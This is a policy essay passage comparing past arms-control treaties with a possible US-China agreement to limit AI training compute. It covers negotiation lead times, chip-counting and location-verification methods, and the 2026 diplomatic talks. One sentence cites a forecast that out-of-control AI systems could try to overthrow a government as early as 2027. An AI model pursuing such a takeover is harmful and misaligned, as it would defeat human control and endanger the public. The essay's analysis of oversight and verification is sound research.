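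| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6.5 years |
| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 12.5 years |
| START II | Early 1992 | January 1993 | Never | None |

The Soviet proposal of May 1955 belongs to the second row. The NPT's total would rise to more than eight years if it were counted from a UN resolution of December 1961 that called for such an agreement.

Agreements that were negotiated quickly were not always more successful. SALT I took the least time of the agreements that entered into force, partly because it left out MIRVs. START II was negotiated in about a year, but it never entered into force and was abandoned nine years later. Most of the long delays had political causes, such as the quarrel over NATO, the Soviet walkout, and the collapse of the Soviet Union after START I was signed but before it entered into force.

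### What the successes had in common

The INF Treaty had two parties and covered a few thousand large objects that inspectors could visit and count. SALT I also had two parties and covered large objects, but it limited launchers even though the danger came from the warheads, and it had no on-site inspections. The number of parties therefore mattered less than whether they were limiting the right thing and could verify compliance.

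The NPT is a partial exception because it has about 190 members. But only a minority of them could have built a bomb without help, and a small group of countries supplied most of the reactors, fuel and equipment. The number of suppliers may therefore matter more for nonproliferation than the number of members.

Frontier AI still resembles the favourable cases in some respects, because a few factories make the chips and the largest data centres are easy to see.

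Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). They argue that nuclear technology has visible infrastructure and a narrow range of uses, whereas civilian and military AI are often identical and are used throughout the economy. To tell them apart, inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control and propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones.

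A limit on the size of training runs avoids part of this problem because it applies to every large run whatever its purpose, just as the INF Treaty applied to every ground-launched missile in the ranges it covered, whatever the warhead. But a compute limit would also stop some useful civilian work. The superpowers lost only weapons under the INF Treaty, because ground-launched missiles have no civilian use.

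The nuclear comparison is least reliable on timing. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and a plutonium bomb today still needs kilograms. Enriching uranium has become easier, though that change took decades. Modern centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity of the gas-diffusion plants that the United States built during the Second World War. If the compute needed to train an AI system of fixed ability falls threefold each year, it reaches a fiftieth of its starting level in about three and a half years.

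The INF Treaty took six and a half years from the start of formal talks to entry into force, and a missile was about as hard to build at the end as at the beginning. If the computing power needed to train a given AI system fell by a factor of three each year, a rate of decline that no nuclear agreement has had to deal with, it would fall by a factor of almost 1,300 over the same period. A system that needed 100,000 H100-equivalents when talks opened would need about 80 when the treaty took effect.

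Centrifuges are a small example of the difficulty. Diffusion plants were hard to conceal because they were enormous and used as much electricity as a city. Centrifuge plants can be much smaller, and Iran built one inside a mountain at Fordow. Western intelligence agencies found it before it was operating, and the United States, Britain and France revealed it in 2009. The agencies had years to search, and the amount of enrichment needed for a bomb did not fall in that time.

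## Biological and chemical agreements, early and late

Governments banned biological weapons just as genetic engineering was beginning, but banned chemical weapons about eighty years after armies first used them on a large scale. The biological treaty did not stop the Soviet Union from building the largest biological weapons programme in history, whereas the chemical treaty led to the destruction of every chemical stockpile its members declared. Only the chemical treaty has inspectors, but the reasons for this complicate the comparison with AI.

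### A ban ahead of the technology

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, he faced growing pressure over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. The United States destroyed its biological stocks in 1971 and 1972.

Diplomats had negotiated about biological and chemical weapons together until Britain proposed a separate biological treaty. Britain presented a draft in July 1969. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then settled the final text with the United States. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the two countries removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on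 26 March 1975, less than six years after the British draft.

The Biological Weapons Convention came early in the technology's development. Researchers at Stanford had only just learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. In February 1975, a month before the treaty took effect, molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the safety of such work. Cobb (2025) describes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* how the organisers kept weapons off the agenda, although one of them, David Baltimore, told the meeting that the technique might be the most potent yet for biological warfare. An American arms control official later assured Baltimore that the treaty also covered new biological weapons. In 1980, the treaty's members agreed that this included weapons made with recombinant DNA.

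They could do so without changing the text because the treaty defines its ban by purpose. It forbids biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, whatever method produced them. Unlike a compute threshold, such a ban does not go out of date. But inspectors would have to judge purpose, and the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon.

### The programme that grew after the ban

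At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, contrasts this with Nixon's decision to end the US offensive programme and says that newly discovered biotechnologies would drive the Soviet effort. The treaty therefore preceded the new weapons, but the Soviet government had already planned to build them.

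Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 Soviet research, development and production facilities, which belonged to three ministries and a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat. Seven or eight reserve plants could together have started producing thousands of tonnes of biological agents within a year of an order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* puts the staff at between 25,000 and 32,000, and other estimates go as high as 65,000. By 1990, the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them, though its stockpiles still contained no genetically modified strains.

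Historians have not established why the Soviet leaders wanted these weapons. An American deception may have influenced them. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent passed false messages to Moscow claiming that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that the deception may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief. Leitenberg, who later interviewed Soviet officials and scientists, concludes that it did not affect the decision. Either way, the treaty gave the United States no means of proving that it had stopped.

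The Biological Weapons Convention gave other countries little chance of proving that the Soviet Union was violating it. When anthrax killed at least 64 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Countries that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the full size of the Soviet biological weapons programme emerged only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

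Even then, the evidence did not lead to compliance. American and British officials raised the matter with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it. That September, Russia agreed to let foreign experts visit its military biological sites, but its negotiators stalled over the details until the talks ended in 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

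This history should worry anyone who expects informers to expose a secret AI project. If about 25,000 people worked on the programme for the sixteen years between Biopreparat's founding in 1973 and the defection of 1989, they did

25,000 × 16 = 400,000 person-years of work

before a senior insider revealed it to the West. At the same rate, a project with 1,000 staff could expect to stay secret for 400 years. The calculation is crude, because the staff grew gradually, many probably knew only their own part, and very few could leave the country. An American AI company would surely leak sooner. A state laboratory in an authoritarian country might not.

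The treaty probably had some effect despite the Soviet violation. Iraq also ran a biological weapons programme, but such weapons never became common. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the convention with a major part in that. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues similarly, noting that governments rarely claim to have biological weapons and that scientists could not admit to working on them. He acknowledges that nobody can be sure what would have happened without a treaty. Many armed forces also doubted that the weapons were useful, which would explain some of the restraint.

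### Trying to add inspections later

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections. In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections would not catch a determined violator and could expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and its drug companies. The negotiations stopped, and members did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty.

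CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) covers the August 2025 meeting at which the group received its first combined draft. A year later, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text. That figure overstates how close the group is to success, because it decides by consensus and members need not keep to the agreed paragraphs if the whole report fails. Most delegations support the report's general direction, but Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and in August 2026 the United States questioned references to "legally binding" verification.

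The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies transfer controls as another deep dispute. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful use, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might help someone make a weapon.

The group's last session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a conference of all members in 2027. The treaty has had no inspectors since it took effect in 1975. Even if the session succeeds, the draft would only create another group to discuss verification, along with bodies for scientific advice and international assistance. The chair has warned that decisions which do not take effect at the 2027 conference might have to wait for the next one, in 2032.

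The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of signing a simple AI treaty early and planning to strengthen it later. Once a treaty exists, members that dislike inspections can block them and still keep the treaty's other benefits. But demanding inspections in 1972 might have prevented any treaty, since the Soviet Union had already refused strict monitoring under the Baruch Plan.

### Gas, from 1899 to 1997

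The first modern attempt to ban chemical weapons was also early. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, before gas shells were an established weapon, governments declared that they would not use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. In April 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres in Belgium, which allowed Germany to argue that it had not broken the rule because a cylinder is not a projectile. Both sides were soon firing gas shells anyway. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War.

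The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but let countries keep them, and many members reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Formal work began in Geneva in 1980 on a treaty that would also ban possession. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians during the 1980s made the need for such a treaty more obvious, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for the largest stockpiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997.

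The convention created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their chemical weapons stocks and factories, and inspectors watch as these are destroyed. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants that handle substances with possible military uses. Any member can request a short-notice inspection on another member's territory, although none has done so.

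| Agreement | Formal talks or first draft | Signed | In force | Time to force | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague gas declaration | May 1899 | July 1899 | September 1900 | 1.3 years | No |
| Geneva Protocol | May 1925 | June 1925 | February 1928 | 2.8 years | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 5.7 years | No |
| Biological verification protocol | January 1995 | Never | Never | None | Proposed |
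| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years | Yes |

The chemical treaty took three times as long as the biological one, partly because negotiators had to work out how inspectors would enter military sites and private factories. Much of the delay was political, so the table does not show how much time inspections alone add to a negotiation.

### Destruction and violations

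Eight countries declared chemical weapons. According to OPCW (2023), inspectors verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes, the last of it at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, together almost all of the total.

Destroying the chemical weapons took 26 years. The United States originally had ten years, and its final deadline, after two extensions, was September 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Russia finished in 2017. An agreement can therefore take effect long before it removes the danger, especially if the banned objects are hard to destroy safely. It would be much easier to destroy AI chips or switch them off than to destroy nerve gas, though the chips' owners would have more reason to resist.

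Inspectors could only verify the destruction of what governments had declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds, and gave up a large stockpile, but Bashar al-Assad's government kept using chemical weapons against civilians. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that Syria had declared 26 sites and that more than 100 others may have been involved in chemical weapons activity. The government that replaced Assad's has given inspectors access, and after their visits in 2025 the OPCW thought Syria should perhaps have declared at least two more locations.

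Britain also accused Russia of using a nerve agent in an attempted murder in Salisbury in 2018. The agent belonged to a family that was missing from the convention's lists of chemicals. It was still illegal because the convention, like the biological treaty, bases its ban on intended use, and so covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. The lists mainly determine what members must declare and what inspectors routinely check, and members added the missing family in 2019. An AI treaty could likewise combine a general ban that does not go out of date with an easily lowered compute threshold that determines where inspectors look.

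The Malaysian Insight's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023) lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspected of keeping undeclared stocks. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty.

These violations are serious, but most are much smaller than the wars for which the superpowers built their stockpiles. No inspectorate could reliably find the few grams of nerve agent needed for an assassination, but the thousands of tonnes needed for gas warfare between large armies are much harder to hide. The chemical treaty has thus restrained the largest uses better than the smallest, and supporters of a late AI agreement hope it would do the same.

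### Why only one treaty has inspectors

Trager's explanation is that governments considered chemical weapons more effective on the battlefield and therefore cared more about catching cheats. He also thinks both bans were easier to agree on because some powerful countries preferred other weapons.

If he is right, an early treaty may be both easy to sign and weak, because governments do not yet value what they are banning and see little point in paying for inspectors. When the technology improves, the ban is still there but nobody can check whether countries comply. AI has probably passed this early stage. Governments already value it, so they would find a treaty harder to accept but would also have more reason to insist on inspections.

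There is also a physical explanation. A country that destroys 30,000 tonnes of chemical weapons needs years and large factories to replace them. Biological agents reproduce, so a country that destroys its stocks can make more if it keeps samples and equipment. Inspectors who watched the stocks burn would therefore learn little about the country's ability to make biological weapons a year later.

### How cheaper DNA changed the problem

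The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is an agreement between governments, which at the time seemed to be the only actors able to run a serious weapons programme. Falling costs have weakened that assumption. Laboratories can now order DNA with a chosen sequence from manufacturers. Between about 2000 and the early 2020s, the price of synthetic genes fell from around ten dollars per letter of genetic code to around ten cents.

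DNA synthesis made it less useful to guard collections of dangerous microbes. In 2002, American scientists announced they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA instead of a natural sample. The Biological Weapons Convention's ban still applied to anyone who made a weapon this way, but governments could no longer enforce it just by controlling samples and watching a few state laboratories.

Cheap DNA did not make biological weapons easy to produce. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its earlier attempts at biological attacks failed. The need for skill remains an obstacle, though AI may reduce it. In August 2026, the working group's chair raised a related concern, mentioning reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

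Governments have responded with measures that do not depend on inspecting one another. In 2004, the United Nations Security Council required every country to ban private groups from making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Members of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that began in 1985 after Iraq used poison gas, coordinate their export controls. They started with chemicals and later added pathogens and biological equipment.

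Governments also encouraged DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. In 2010, the United States issued its first guidance, which was voluntary. Screening depends on most laboratories buying DNA from specialised companies, much as chip controls depend on there being few chip factories. Screening would become less effective if laboratories commonly made their own DNA.

Public-health preparation works whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, so governments have reason to pay for it even if they doubt that anyone will attack. But international agreement on it is slow. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed the rules for sharing pathogens and the resulting vaccines. WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) described progress in September. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte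 bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* reported that there was still no agreement by the ninth round of talks and that the new target was May 2027.

These measures can also hinder the treaty. CBW Events calls trade restrictions probably the hardest issue facing the working group, because importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals and exporting countries want to make the decision alone. An AI treaty that relied on export controls for chips would probably provoke the same argument.

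Change was also slower in biology than in AI. A hundredfold fall over twenty years is about 1.26-fold a year, far below even the threefold estimate for AI training compute.

### Chips as stockpiles, models as cultures

Advanced AI chips today resemble chemical stockpiles more than biological weapons, because large quantities are hard to hide and ownership is concentrated. The United States and Russia held almost all the declared chemical weapons, and the United States and China have about 82 per cent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022. The OPCW's visits to commercial plants show that inspectors can work in an industry with many civilian uses. This bears on the worry that AI inspections would expose too many secrets, though chemical plants are probably an easier case, because inspectors can look for particular substances without learning everything a company does.

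An AI treaty could require governments to give up more than the chemical treaty did. Chemical weapons had lost much of their military appeal by 1993 and had no economic value, so their owners gave up little. Data centres earn money, and a government might believe that the next one will decide a war. The chemical treaty is therefore good evidence that a late agreement can be verified while the objects it covers are still bulky, but much weaker evidence that governments will want such an agreement.

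If the necessary hardware became small and common, AI would be more like biology. Inspectors would find ordinary equipment in thousands of places and would have to work out what people were doing with it. A copied model would resemble a microbial culture, because people could use one copy to make as many more as their hardware could run. States could still forbid dangerous uses, check customers and prepare for attacks, and the biological treaty suggests that such a ban has some value. But it would not make them confident enough in a rival's promise to stop their own projects.

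Signing an AI treaty early would help most if governments used the time to set up inspections while the hardware was still easy to spot. The negotiators of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had a similar opportunity, since few countries then had the laboratories and trained staff for a large biological weapons programme. Inspectors starting then could have recorded who owned what and learned what normal activity looked like. They might still have missed some Soviet sites, but hiding dozens of them would have been much harder.

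## How long an AI agreement would take

Arms agreements with limits that other countries could verify took three to 17 years from formal talks to entry into force. An AI agreement might be quicker, because two governments could settle most of it and the simplest inspection methods already exist. The lead time consists of negotiation, domestic approval and setting up inspections. Both governments must first decide that they want an agreement, and the amount of hardware needed for a dangerous system keeps falling in the meantime.

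### Waiting for a decision

In a 2023 study of the prospects for AI agreements, Oliver Guest used the term "risk awareness moment" for the point after which policymakers are so worried about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. He forecast that the United States and its allies could conclude an agreement with China about four years after that moment. The agreement would prohibit training runs likely to produce powerful AI with the wrong goals. Guest gave a 70 per cent chance that it would enter into force within six months of the end of negotiations.

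A study posted on an online forum used Guest's figures to estimate whether such an agreement could come in time. The author weighted reasons for and against in a spreadsheet and put the chance that a risk awareness moment was already happening at 44 per cent for American policymakers and 57 per cent for Chinese ones. The author expected inspections to become fully effective six to twelve months after the agreement entered into force, or in as little as one to three months with enough preparation. Overall, the author estimated at least a 40 per cent chance that the agreement would arrive while it could still help.

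On these figures, working inspections would come five to five and a half years after the risk awareness moment. The author's own first guess for the negotiations was one or two years, which would reduce the total to between two and three and a half years. Most of the forecast therefore depends on the estimated length of the negotiations, which the author took from Guest.

The probabilities are also personal judgements, and an agreement needs both countries. If the two governments' levels of alarm were independent, the chance that both were already alarmed enough would be 0.44 × 0.57, or about 25 per cent. One of the examples of a quick start is misleading. The organisation that prepares for the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty began work in the year the treaty was signed, but the treaty has still not entered into force.

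The study gave a 60 per cent chance of a risk awareness moment by 2026. That forecast is hard to score because nobody has defined exactly what would count as one. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll from early October in which 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. VOA reported that in November Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. But many voters worry about jobs or electricity, and they might prefer a national law to a treaty that brought in foreign inspectors. The forum study left out public opinion because its author doubted how much it affects policy.

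### Whether the United States needs a treaty

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues that the United States has little reason to want an international AI agreement. Its companies build most frontier models, and it controls much of the chip supply chain. If Americans wanted to restrain AI, Congress or the states could do most of it without other countries' agreement. Inspections would also give outsiders access to secrets about models and training, which the United States and China are both starting to guard closely. Leicht thinks other countries are unlikely to force an agreement, since they have no leverage over either country.

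National law may be enough for deepfakes, but an American law would not stop a Chinese company from building superintelligence. Scher and Thiergart accept that the United States might not need a treaty if strict chip controls and very good security preserved its lead, at least in the short term. But Chinese models are only months behind and smuggled chips are already in China, so this alternative looks fragile.

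Some American developers have their own reasons to want common rules. OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future* that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors meet similar standards. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Common standards would reduce that disadvantage, although OpenAI is asking for an agreement among developers rather than a treaty with inspectors.

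Wagman (2026) thinks in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries could make a safety pact without trust if they agreed on warning signs and enforceable brakes. This answers the objection that rivals cannot cooperate, but Leicht mainly doubts whether the American government wants to.

The other argument against Leicht is urgency. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments are able to slow development more sharply. Christiano, who until this year led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, thinks an out-of-control group of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. If he is right, the United States has a much stronger interest in restraint than Leicht allows, but a treaty that takes four years to negotiate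 would come too late for the first danger.

### The talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. China's government confirmed plans for a formal dialogue in May, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported the first one on 24 September, four months later. That day, Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quoted President Trump as saying that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

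After Trump's summit with President Xi, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. The arrangement resembles a crisis hotline, which can work without either country limiting anything.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims more fully on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. None of these aims involves a limit on AI development, but Bessent said the two countries would need to manage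 new kinds of risk together as the technology advanced.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed not to launch any major military operation without a human involved. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports that he also said this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

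The military understanding is unwritten and sets a weak precedent for a treaty. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's account refers to keeping AI under human control but mentions no specific limits on military systems. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new promise.

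Trump's own position is unclear. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that in Shenzhen he rejected "globalist regulation" and then promised not to let anything "control or stifle" AI. A day later he told journalists in Washington that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or give a timetable. He also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, which would rule out Plan A's idea of placing new American ones in Mongolia.

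The two remarks need not conflict, because Trump may object to a worldwide regulator but accept a deal with Xi. Officials expected the two leaders to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. But exchanging testing methods does not count as negotiating limits, so the lead time for a compute treaty has not begun.

### Negotiation and ratification

Once great powers want an agreement, they can write one quickly. Leicht mentions the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships. An expensive naval race continued for years after the First World War, until Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. Delegates then finished the treaty in less than three months, between November 1921 and February 1922, though ratification took another eighteen months.

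AI negotiators might find it harder to finish because their governments' aims could change during the talks. Leicht gives the example of the European Union's AI Act. Officials began it as a technical law about consumer products, but AI became politically important before they finished. Senior politicians then reconsidered earlier compromises, and the law nearly failed. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. A treaty that begins with incident reports and ends with limits on superintelligence could have the same problem. The talks would then slow further, because new AI systems would give governments new reasons to reopen the text each year.

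The next step is approval at home, which in the United States means that two-thirds of the senators present must vote for a treaty before the president can ratify it. A president can avoid this vote by making the agreement on his own authority. President Obama did not submit the 2015 Iran nuclear deal to the Senate as a treaty, and President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018. A similar AI deal could take effect soon after the two leaders agreed, but China could not be sure the next president would keep it. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so if serious talks began in early 2027 and lasted two years, his successor would have to carry out the agreement.

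### Which inspections could start now

Scher and Thiergart distinguish methods that inspectors could use immediately from those that need more research. Their estimates date from November 2024.

| Method | What it would show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations, site visits, chip counts and cameras | Where declared chips are and whether any leave | Usable now, with physical access |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Whether staff know of hidden work | Needs no new technology |
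| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the groups cannot train a large model together | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
| Secure processors attached to AI chips | Whether chips are doing the declared work | Under two years for one design |
| Chips that report their own location | Roughly where each chip is | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Repeating part of a company's declared work | Whether the company's records are true | Needs a data centre that both countries trust |

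A chip could report its location by answering signals from servers in known places. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its signal, the reply came from no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart consider tamper-proofing essential because a government that extracted the key could use another computer near the server to answer in the chip's place.

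Inspectors who count chips still don't know what the chips are computing. A data centre could keep a record of its computing, and inspectors could verify enough of it to show that the unverified chip-hours were too few for a prohibited run. On H100s running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so inspectors would have to verify more than 90 per cent of them to rule out a prohibited run that month. Over a year the figure rises to more than 99 per cent, because a cheat could spread the run across the year, using a little unverified time each month.

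Inspectors could avoid some of this accounting by installing slow cables that permit inference but not large training runs. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code.

Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many agreements even if they were needed very soon, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. But the methods that are ready first are also the most intrusive. Leicht notes that researchers have worked on making verification technically possible but not on making it acceptable to suspicious governments. A government might wait years for a secure chip attachment rather than admit foreign inspectors now.

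That wait could be long. Scher and Thiergart thought one design for secure processors could be ready in less than two years, and that owners could add it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues estimated that sufficiently secure devices were still two to five years away. The two estimates may assume different levels of security, but they give little reason to expect the devices to be ready in time for a treaty signed in 2027.

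### What each year of delay costs

The table applies the threefold and sixfold rates of algorithmic progress to the lead time. In the middle columns, a dangerous system needs 100,000 H100-equivalents when talks begin. The last two columns give the starting requirement at which the system would still need 10,000, roughly the detection limit for open research, at the end of the lead time.

| Lead time | Chips needed at the end, 3× a year | Chips needed at the end, 6× a year | Starting requirement that leaves 10,000, 3× a year | Starting requirement that leaves 10,000, 6× a year |
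|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33,000 | 17,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 2 years | 11,000 | 2,800 | 90,000 | 360,000 |
| 3 years | 3,700 | 460 | 270,000 | 2.2 million |
| 5 years | 410 | 13 | 2.4 million | 78 million |

If the dangerous system needed 100,000 chips when talks began, even a three-year lead time, the shortest among the nuclear agreements, would be too long at either rate of progress. With a five-year lead time and sixfold progress, an agreement would be in time only if the system initially needed 78 million chips, nearly four times the number of advanced AI chips in the world now.

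Months spent deciding whether to negotiate delay an agreement as much as months spent negotiating. If the two governments exchanged testing methods for a year before negotiating limits, a requirement of 100,000 chips would have fallen to 33,000 or 17,000 by the time those negotiations began.

### Ways to shorten the lead time

Governments can prepare inspections before they agree on a treaty. If talks and the development of secure devices each took two years, doing both at once would take two years instead of four. The organisation for the 1996 test-ban treaty has built a worldwide monitoring network that detected all of North Korea's nuclear tests, even though the treaty is not in force. For AI, governments could register chips, train inspectors and build a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart list trusted data centres and chip tracking among the tasks that have to start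 early.

American AI companies are already arranging audits for domestic purposes. Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026) reports that, under a voluntary accord with the White House, the companies promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors will check safety measures, not look for prohibited training runs, and they will not answer to China. But they could become a pool of people who know how to inspect an AI developer.

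Diplomats can also draft the text in advance. Leicht expects most AI agreements to follow a shock, such as a major cyberattack, when leaders may have only days to act. He recommends short, separate proposals that they could adopt without accepting a whole system of regulation. In a crisis, a finished clause on registering chips would be more useful than a long treaty that officials still had to adapt, such as MIRI's full draft.

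Starting with the United States and China would mean persuading fewer governments. The United Nations has discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 without producing a binding treaty, and the effort recently suffered a setback. Goldberg explains in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that governments disagree about what makes AI dangerous, with developed and developing countries particularly divided. Two governments could avoid much of that argument. They would still need help from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to control the chip supply chain, so the agreement would have to start with a small group. Other countries could join later, before they had enough chips to train a dangerous system.

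Countries could avoid waiting for ratification through provisional application, in which signatories agree to follow some or all of a treaty before it legally enters into force. They applied the main postwar trade agreement, the GATT, this way for more than forty years from 1948. In an AI treaty, chip registration and inspections could begin on the day of signature. But a country can usually end provisional application easily, and a government may lack the legal power to restrain its companies until its legislature acts.

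Staged commitments let the simplest limits begin while talks continue. In November 2013, Iran and six world powers reached an interim nuclear agreement, and Iran began limiting its uranium enrichment two months later. They did not reach the full deal until July 2015. An interim AI agreement could cap training runs at the current largest size and give inspectors access to the biggest data centres. It would not cover smaller clusters at first, so governments would have to agree on the next stage before those clusters grew large enough to matter. The interim deal with Iran also depended on inspectors who were already working there, while an AI agreement would have no existing inspectors to rely on.

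A treaty should also let officials lower its compute threshold without another round of ratification. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can tighten the schedules for chemicals it already covers, and the change binds every member about six months after notification. Without a similar rule, if training became three times as efficient each year, after five years a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP could do the work of one that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. The treaty could also lower the threshold to a third of its previous level every year unless both governments agreed otherwise. A country that wanted to keep the old limit would then have to persuade its rival, whereas under MIRI's draft either country can let an urgent reduction lapse.

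OpenAI proposes thresholds based on capability. Developers would have to show better safeguards before passing each one. It suggests measuring capability with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, together with other tests. A limit on measured capability would not become outdated when algorithms improved. But inspectors cannot test a model before its training begins, so a treaty could use compute to decide which training runs need permission and capability tests to decide when those runs must stop.

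If governments combined these measures, the lead time might fall to about 16 months: a year for two countries to finish a prepared text, no wait for ratification, and the 120 days that MIRI's draft allows for registering chips. In that time, threefold progress a year would reduce a requirement of 100,000 chips to about 23,000. Inspectors could probably still find a facility of that size if little effort had gone into hiding it. Sixfold progress a year would reduce the requirement to about 9,200 chips, slightly below the detection limit.
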